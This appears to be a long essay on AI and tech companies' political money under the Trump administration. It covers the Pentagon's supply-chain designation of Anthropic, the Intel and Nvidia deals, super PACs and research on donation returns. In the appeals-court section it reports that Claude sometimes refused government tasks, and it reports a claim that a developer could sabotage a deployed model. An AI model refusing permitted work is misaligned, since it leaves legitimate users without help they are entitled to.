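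The timing supports the pressure view. The lawsuits were no stronger in 2025 than in 2022, but Trump, who had brought them, was now president. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that Trump had raised the lawsuit himself over dinner with Zuckerberg at Mar-a-Lago the previous November, and had signaled that it had to end before Zuckerberg could come "into the tent". This was probably both a threat and an offer.

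The payments may have a more innocent explanation, since companies often settle weak lawsuits to be rid of them. Meta's $25 million was about 80 minutes of its 2024 revenue. McChesney would also expect a modest sum, so the size of the payment does little to show which explanation is right. X's settlement fits the pressure view poorly, because Musk was working for Trump at the time and had little to fear from him. X's payment looks more like a gift to an ally.

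### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether the government punishes a technology company that refuses a demand, although nobody asked Anthropic for a donation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

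Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

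Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, thought a supplier should not decide how the military used a lawful tool. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no vendor could have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the government or its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

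Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

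Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California it challenged the orders of February 27 and the designation made under a procurement statute that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Lin suspended these measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that the designation violated the procurement statute.

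The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not see or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Michael also hurt the government's case by emailing Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency began deploying it.

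The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and praised its work. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and did not order it to keep using Claude.

The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, three judges declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a contained financial loss for one company against the danger of courts managing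 the military's AI supply during a war.

On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change its behavior through updates, and that Claude had sometimes refused government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. The majority did not require proof of malice, and it rejected the free speech claim that Lin had accepted. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to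 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee who had criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

Lin objected that this kind of reasoning would apply to every company that sells AI models. The government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which left only its distrust of Anthropic as a reason. But judges usually defer to the executive branch on military procurement, and the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want a supplier that set no conditions. This may justify replacing Anthropic, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude too, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

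On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government answered that the case raised no question important enough for the full court, Foretek reported on November 18 (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided when Morse wrote on November 20.

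That same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained that the company barred the use of its software for managing battles and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is broader than the two prohibitions in Lin's account.

The dispute fits the pressure view's prediction about refusal. Anthropic lost business it already had, and the government tried to take away much more. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and Kopstein also cited the case as an example of what happens to companies out of favor. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Lin did not rely on that claim, and a donation might not have settled an argument about autonomous weapons.

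Anthropic also survived. It went public in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, despite the designation and a separate order in June that forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lin's injunction protected it from the worst of the losses, so other companies cannot be sure of faring as well. But the president's threats have limits. *Trump’s Constitutional Dictatorship* (Danner, 2026) reviews an inside account of the administration in which Trump repeatedly backs down when the consequences of his actions become too severe.

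### Intel, Nvidia and the hard case

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent. The government paid for the shares, at $20.47 each, with $8.9 billion in federal awards that Intel was already due to receive. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority control of its chip manufacturing business.

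Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to get without giving up any. That looks like extraction, and it followed a public attack on the man who had to agree to the deal. But the deal also freed Intel from profit-sharing conditions on an earlier grant, and Intel, which was struggling, may have welcomed a powerful shareholder. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, doubts that the Commerce Department had the legal authority to buy the shares.

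Nvidia is a harder case for both views, because it faced a threat, agreed to pay and then won something valuable. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier export limits, and it took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell there. In August the government agreed to license sales by Nvidia and its rival AMD in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Daily Friend's *America's national security is now for sale* (2025) called the arrangement extortion.

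Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a rule for collecting the money. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the government got 25 percent. In January 2026 the administration turned that share into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

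A fair test of the pressure view is to compare Nvidia's position after each deal with its position before the threat. Before April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China and keep all the revenue. The August deal let it sell the chip there again in exchange for a share of the revenue, so Nvidia was paying to recover something it had lost, which fits the pressure view. The December decision on the H200 fits the purchase view better. Nvidia had not been free to sell that chip in China before 2025, so the decision gave it a new market, even though the government took a quarter of the proceeds.

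Unlike the politicians McChesney described, who introduce a bill only so that someone will pay them to drop it, the administration gave national security as its reason for restricting the H20 and may have been sincere. The money was also meant for the government, not for Trump or his campaign. Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard, more accurately calls the government in this kind of arrangement a rentier, which charges companies for access to a market it controls. He questions whether such a charge is a tax that only Congress may impose, and doubts that a company can realistically decline when the president proposes a deal.

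### Why both views can be right

The powers a president can use to hurt a company also make his favor valuable. Trump could charge Nvidia for lifting a restriction and then charge it again for a new permission, and Huang had good reasons to accept both times. As a review published by the Independent Institute notes, McChesney offered rent extraction as an addition to the theory that companies buy favors. He never claimed that all political payments are extortion.

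Executives may also have hoped for gains and feared losses at the same time. DataGovHub (2025), a research program at George Washington University, wrote that the technology leaders at the inauguration hoped for lighter regulation, but that many might regret their support only a couple of months later. Many business leaders were unhappy with what followed, which The New Republic describes as "government by shakedown". The magazine cites a survey in which 71 percent of chief executives said that Trump's tariffs had hurt their businesses. This counts against the idea that business in general bought what it wanted, although it is compatible with a few companies getting AI rules they liked. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Joseph Stiglitz criticizes the administration's moves toward state control of AI companies, but he also sees the influence of Zuckerberg and Musk in an official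 document that rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

The best remedy depends on which motive was stronger. If companies are buying policy, a cap on inaugural gifts would make that harder. McChesney opposed limits on giving because he thought companies unable to pay would suffer the threatened harm instead, and he predicted that politicians would find other forms of payment. The library fund, the ballroom and the Intel shares suggest his prediction was right. His first argument is less convincing, since Lin's injunction protected Anthropic without a payment. Sandler would rather limit what the president can threaten or offer. He wants Congress to decide when the government may take shares or fees from a company, and an independent body to make the individual investments.

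## The view that this is ordinary advocacy for a national project

When Sam Altman gave $1 million to the 2025 inauguration, he said that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI". He added that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead", according to Nover's *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund*. Perplexity, an AI search company that gave the same amount, wanted to "be a good partner to the administration". On this view, AI is a national project that the government and the companies can only carry out together. Its supporters see the companies as making their case as American industries always have, rather than buying anything or paying protection money.

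The administration describes the relationship in much the same way. The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) called it a "public-private collaboration" and quoted Altman thanking Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation President". In 2016 Altman had called Trump "unfit to be President". The 2025 statements show how both sides want the public to see them, but they are weak evidence of what anyone privately thinks.

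Before the 2024 election, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) explained why it was entering politics. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) called the firm's partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back any candidate friendly to technology and oppose any who wanted to stifle it. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that startups suffered from bad policy partly because they lacked the presence in Washington that big companies have. The firm has billions of dollars in AI startups, so it stands to gain financially from the policies it supports. Its founders would probably not see that as a criticism, since they argue that startups' interests should be represented too.

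The firm also helped to fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In its launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its two leaders told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to Fortune (2025). The launch statement did not mention children, but by May 2026 the leaders were also promising to protect "the safety of kids, users and communities", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

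### The right to petition and the habit of giving

The First Amendment protects the right of companies, as well as individuals, "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". The same right covers the industry's opponents. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and unions and safety organizations also lobby.

An inaugural gift is harder to describe as ordinary advocacy than a petition is, because it comes with no stated request. In January 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet wrote to seven companies that had given at least $1 million or whose chief executives had. *Warren, Bennet Question Big Tech CEOs on Million-Dollar Gifts* (2025), from Warren's office, listed federal investigations or cases against all seven. OpenAI, for example, faced one investigation into harm to consumers and another into whether it had misled investors.

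Altman posted the senators' letter online and added, "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats". He said the questions confused him because he had given his own money and OpenAI had made no decision. Axios reported both replies in *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025). His first point is a fair challenge to the senators' consistency. The second is less convincing, because an OpenAI spokesperson answered the letter by saying Altman looked forward to working with the new administration.

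Defenders can also say that companies give to every inauguration. AT&T says it has done so for more than three decades, whichever party won, and Microsoft helped pay for Barack Obama's in 2013, Trump's in 2017 and Biden's in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft donates $1 million to Trump inauguration*. Those two companies do give routinely. But Roth's *Lawmakers press Meta, Apple, Google, and others on massive Trump donations* reports that most of the technology donors gave less to Biden's inauguration than to Trump's in 2025, and that Meta and OpenAI gave nothing to Biden's. OpenAI was still a small company in 2021, but Meta was already one of the largest in the world, so habit does not explain Meta's gift to Trump.

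Ordinary advocacy should also be open about who is speaking. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that political groups should be honest about whom they represent. It also said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had earlier told CNN that the company stayed out of such groups to keep control of its political spending.

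Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* complicated this account. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied it. Lehane had advised the super PAC when it was starting up, but OpenAI said he was no longer involved. Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

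Leading the Future's advertisements are often about immigration or the cost of living and don't mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The Constitution probably protects most of this. But voters who see an advertisement about immigration have no reason to suspect that AI investors paid for it.

### What officials can learn from independent testers

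Officials cannot write sensible rules for frontier AI without talking to the people who build it, and they sometimes ask the companies for help. Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress in 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his statement.

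However, a company that drafts a bill contributes policy judgments as well as technical knowledge. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of large-scale harm, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Engineers can estimate how likely such an event is, but they have no special authority on whether 50 casualties is the right threshold.

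Independent testers could give officials much of the technical knowledge without the company's preferences. They can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, try to get around its safeguards, and compare the results with the developer's claims. They would still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models and records of what went wrong inside the company. Officials would therefore also need reporting requirements for developers, like those that Casper and colleagues recommend.

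Governments can hire people able to do this work. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts found capable staff. But a national testing system hardly exists yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that policymakers would still have to build most of what the system needed, including the organizations to do the assessing.

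The companies also disagree about how much power testers should have. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not stop a release, while the framework Anthropic published eight days later would let the government block or reverse one. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports of the results. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Anthropic's federal draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to go easy on the developer.

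Officials rely on what the companies tell them partly because nobody has built a good alternative. This is a strong reason both to consult the companies and to pay for testers who can check their claims.

### Construction and the race with China

Data centers and the power plants that supply them depend on the federal government for environmental permits, rules on interstate power lines and sometimes land. Even companies on bad terms with the administration want those decisions made quickly. In its response to the White House's 2025 AI plan, Anthropic applauded the commitment to streamline permits for data centers and energy, but also asked for strict export controls and standards on transparency in AI development. Wanting fast permits therefore does not give a company a reason to want light rules on models. It also does not explain why a company would pay for an inauguration, unless executives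 believe that agencies move faster for companies the president likes. That belief may be correct, but a gift made for that reason would be a payment for better treatment.

Defenders most often cite China as the reason to move quickly. In its recommendations for the 2025 plan, a16z warned that rules that left no room for small companies risked "surrendering America's leadership position to other countries, particularly China". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued in August 2026 that a regulatory agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He said this would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

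This argument is strongest on data center construction. Training and running frontier models takes enormous computing power, and a country that waits years for power lines will have less of it than a rival that does not. Anyone who thinks American leadership in AI matters therefore has a good reason to want data centers built faster.

Whether safety rules slow anything that matters depends on the rule. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, which takes some staff time but does not delay a training run or a data center. Sacks's objection has more force against mandatory approval before release. A long queue for approval would postpone sales, which help pay for the next model, though the company could continue its research while it waited.

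Kahn points out that China already has some stricter AI laws than the United States, on data labeling and identifying AI-generated content. This only partly answers Sacks, because a labeling rule does not make a company wait for approval. Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Horowitz had used the nuclear example to argue against regulation, saying that misguided rules killed the nuclear power industry. Both can be right, since rules for handling dangerous material are different from rules that make a power plant too slow to build.

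People who agree on beating China disagree about how to do it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) argued that selling advanced chips to China threatened the American lead far more than one state law that covered only the largest companies. Less than two months later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Each policy also suits the company that recommends it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them.

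### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball makes the most careful case that regulation could make capture worse. He starts from public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives.

Professions that AI threatens could lobby a single agency, for instance, to require that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball says such groups have "a legitimate right to advocate for their interests", but he wants legislatures to settle these conflicts openly rather than hand them to an agency that treats them as technical questions.

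Ball would instead have competing private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers may pick the most lenient certifier, and Ball proposes safeguards against this race to the bottom. He has less of an answer to the fact that legislatures can be lobbied too. Super PACs can spend against a member of Congress at the next election, but not against an agency's staff.

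Ball also claims that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades, meaning rules that keep rivals out. He supports this with a footnote quoting the legal scholar Lina Khan on how Amazon grew by finding ways around antitrust law. That one retailer did well under existing law is little evidence about what AI companies ask for.

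### Whether large labs seek rules that hurt smaller rivals

Sacks believes that at least one of the companies wants a barrier against competitors. In October 2025 he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accused the company of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports.

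The rules that Anthropic has supported count against the simplest version of this charge. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt from both. Amodei says he tries to write proposals that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones.

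Lawfare notes that startups dispute that the exemptions spare them. Costs could spread through contracts, as the law firm Baker Botts expects the practices in Anthropic's draft bill to shape what business customers demand from AI vendors (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Anthropic's framework also suggests that as dangerous models become cheaper to train, the law may need a threshold based on what a model can do, which could bring in smaller companies. But neither possibility shows that Anthropic wants to hurt startups, and a company with that aim would be unlikely to have proposed the exemptions.

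Critics who want stricter rules accuse Anthropic of proposing too little enforcement. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz complained that the draft had weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. He concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also found the draft weaker, but suggested more sympathetically that a company might not trust a president who dislikes it with emergency powers over its models. That would be understandable after Anthropic's year with the Pentagon. Either way, a company that wanted to use the government against its rivals would have asked for a stronger regulator.

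The best evidence for the charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. They compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and both companies have warned policymakers about the dangers of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A revenue exemption would not help a small developer if the law made it hard to release such models.

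The companies do have a safety argument. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it, and that is true even if the company saying so sells a closed model. Amodei says he wants rules that allow for open weights. OpenAI has released an open model and says that Chinese progress is not a reason to oppose openness, but it has not explained how its proposed national framework would treat such models. If either company supported a requirement that no open-weight model could meet, such as the ability to shut off every copy, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

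## The view that political money buys less than it seems to

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million that year, while hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake. If companies could buy policy at that price, they should have spent far more. Tullock's question is a problem both for people who think companies are buying policy and for people who think companies are paying for protection, because both groups believe the payments matter.

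Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, restated the puzzle with figures from around the 2000 election.

| Industry | Political giving in 2000 | Federal money at stake in a year | Federal dollars per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | About 10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | About 6,700 |
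| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports | About 770 |
| Oil and gas companies | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | About 50 |

The defense figure exaggerates the return on donations, since a contractor has to build the weapons and keeps only the profit. The sugar subsidy is a clearer example. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985, and the economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without their money the House would have voted down a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over the next five years. Returns that high should attract every large company, yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no PAC. Legal limits did not hold back the companies that had one, since only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates came close to the maximum.

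The small size of these donations looks even stranger beside AI companies' capital spending. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. At that rate, the company spends $1 million, the standard inaugural gift from a large technology company, in under two and a half minutes. Weiss (2025), in *Crypto firms gave $18M to Trump's inauguration*, put the whole 2025 inaugural fund at $239 million. That is about a thousandth of Amazon's planned capital spending.

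Most of Amazon's construction would go ahead whatever Washington did. But suppose one federal decision could save or cost the company 1 percent of that budget, or $2.2 billion. A $1 million gift would then be worth making if it raised the chance of a favorable decision by 0.05 percentage points. An executive could approve the gift while believing that inaugural gifts almost never work, so it is poor evidence that the company expected much in return. It is harder to explain why companies don't give a hundred times as much.

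### Why companies do not give more

Ansolabehere and colleagues think companies give little because they get little in return. Politicians mainly need votes, and they can raise most of their money from ordinary people. In 2000 about 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each, and they can hardly have expected a personal return. Ansolabehere and colleagues compare such giving to charity, which people give because they care about the cause and can afford it. They found much the same among 94 top executives at 12 large corporations, including Microsoft, who gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics in 1997 and 1998. Spending on races for governor rose with personal incomes and the closeness of the race, but not with the size of the state budget.

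This account is harder to apply to 2026 because it depends on candidates being able to do without large donors, and it dates from before companies could give unlimited sums to super PACs. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million is far more than the $115 in that account. A very rich couple may still give that much out of conviction, but a politician would miss it more than a small donation.

Influence may also be valuable but cheap because many politicians offer it. A company that finds one senator too expensive can try another. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) combines this explanation with uncertainty about returns. Some companies lobby heavily and get nothing, while others spend very little and gain a lot, so the average return is modest even though the famous cases look spectacular. Competition among sellers should matter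 much less at the White House, because only one person can sell a president's decision. The $22 million that Meta and YouTube each sent to projects Trump favored looks more like a single seller's price than the $1 million gifts do.

Spending totals could also miss the most influential money, because it may never be spent. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) compares researchers who count only donations to police who judge the role of guns in robbery by counting the shots fired. A member of Congress who knows that an AI super PAC has $100 million may avoid offending it, so the super PAC never has to advertise in that district. This is plausible but difficult to test, because a successful threat leaves no spending to measure.

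The insurance explanation fits the inaugural gifts best. Dozens of the companies and trade groups that acknowledged paying for the 2025 inauguration lobby the government, and many had sharply criticized Trump, according to NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term*. Microsoft doubled its usual gift to $1 million and Google more than tripled its own, GZERO Media reported. Insurance is a small payment to protect something valuable, and in most years it returns nothing. A gift made for the same reason may look wasted even if it was sensible.

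Companies may also give little to campaigns because they fear being punished for backing the losing candidate. Inaugural donors do not run that risk, since the election is already over.

### Votes and share prices

Most researchers who doubt the power of donations have studied Congress. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes how members vote. In three out of four tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

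They also analyzed the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members for their votes between 1978 and 1994. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a score at most 2 points higher, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30 points. That small difference linked to money disappeared when they compared each member's votes only with the same member's votes in other years.

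Donors probably have the least influence over recorded votes, because a legislator's opponents can use those votes in the next campaign. A company may care more about one clause in a bill, or about a bill that never leaves committee, and these studies would not detect influence on either.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided this problem in a 2020 study by looking at share prices. If a company benefits in any way from having a candidate it supported in office, investors should bid up its shares when that candidate wins. Large and successful companies are better at picking winners, which would skew a simple comparison. The researchers therefore concentrated on very close races, which are largely decided by luck, and compared companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost.

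Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence* (2017) describes a study of nearly 150,000 PAC contributions in 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. When a candidate backed by a company won, the company's value rose by an average of 0.05 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The study also tracked betting odds in 119 Senate races and found no significant gain in a company's value as its candidate became more likely to win.

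In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they could rule out an average gain above 0.3 percent of a company's value. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 in an election cycle, so a gain at that limit would be $3 million, or 800 times what it gave. Tullock's puzzle could therefore still hold. The study is good evidence that one more friendly officeholder does not greatly change a company's value, but it cannot show that the donation was a bad deal. Spenkuch also pointed out that the close races leave out the most powerful legislators, who tend to win easily, and that companies have other ways to seek influence, such as lobbying.

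Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and got a much larger result. After close special elections for Congress, companies that had backed the winner did better than companies that had backed the loser, by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. A special election usually fills one vacant seat, so investors' reactions are easier to interpret than on a night when hundreds of seats are at stake. But close special elections are rare, so a few unusual companies can distort the average, which is why the larger study deserves more weight.

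Donations to parties may be different. In 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, giving Democrats control of the Senate. *The Jeffords Effect* (2024) reports that a company that had given the Republicans $250,000, the average among Republican donors in the sample, lost 0.8 percent of its market value that week. Companies could then give parties unlimited "soft money", so these donations resemble inaugural gifts more than PAC checks do. But companies that expect to do well under Republicans tend to give to them, so their shares might have fallen as far without the donations.

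Investors also seem to react little when the rules on giving change. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate donations, and found no apparent effect on the companies concerned. It concludes that the belief that donations bring very high returns is "almost surely wrong". That is too confident if some companies give under pressure, because a ban on donations would hurt companies that buy favors but help those that pay to avoid harm, and the two effects could cancel out.

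### Meetings with officials

The best evidence that donors get special treatment comes from Kalla and Broockman, who ran the first randomized experiment on the question. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group, asked 191 House members of one party to meet local people, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, about a bill to ban a chemical. The emails to the offices were identical except that 64, chosen at random, described the people as "local campaign donors" and the other 127 described them as "local constituents".

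Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent). The two groups of offices were about equally likely to offer a meeting with somebody, so the donor label mainly affected how senior that person was. The email did not claim that anyone had given to the member, and it named no amounts. A donor who has handed the member a large check in person would presumably get better access.

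The access was real, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether it affected policy. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials treated political donors better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials*). The law requires officials to answer such requests. Donor status may matter more when officials have a choice, as when a member of Congress decides whether to accept a meeting.

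Companies also pay lobbyists for their connections. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch to the new committee's issues. Lobbyists who sold only expertise would have stayed with their old subject.

*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2017) is the research closest to the question of executives meeting a president. It used White House visitor records from 2009 through 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency, and found that companies' shares did unusually well when their executives met key policymakers. The companies also seemed to win more government contracts and more regulatory relief afterward.

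Important companies get more meetings and may do better even without them. Brown and Huang therefore looked at canceled meetings, which did not raise share prices, according to Reason's *Access to Obama White House Brought Companies Better Stock Performance, Study Shows*. After Trump won in 2016, the shares of companies with access to Obama's White House fell about 0.8 percent behind those of similar companies within three days. Investors evidently valued the access and did not expect it to carry over to the new administration. But the study does not show whether companies benefited from favors or from information. An executive may have told officials something useful or learned about a coming policy before competitors did.

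### A tax break and the China tariffs

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is 22,000 percent. In 2004 Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 percent. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* that companies that lobbied for the break gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

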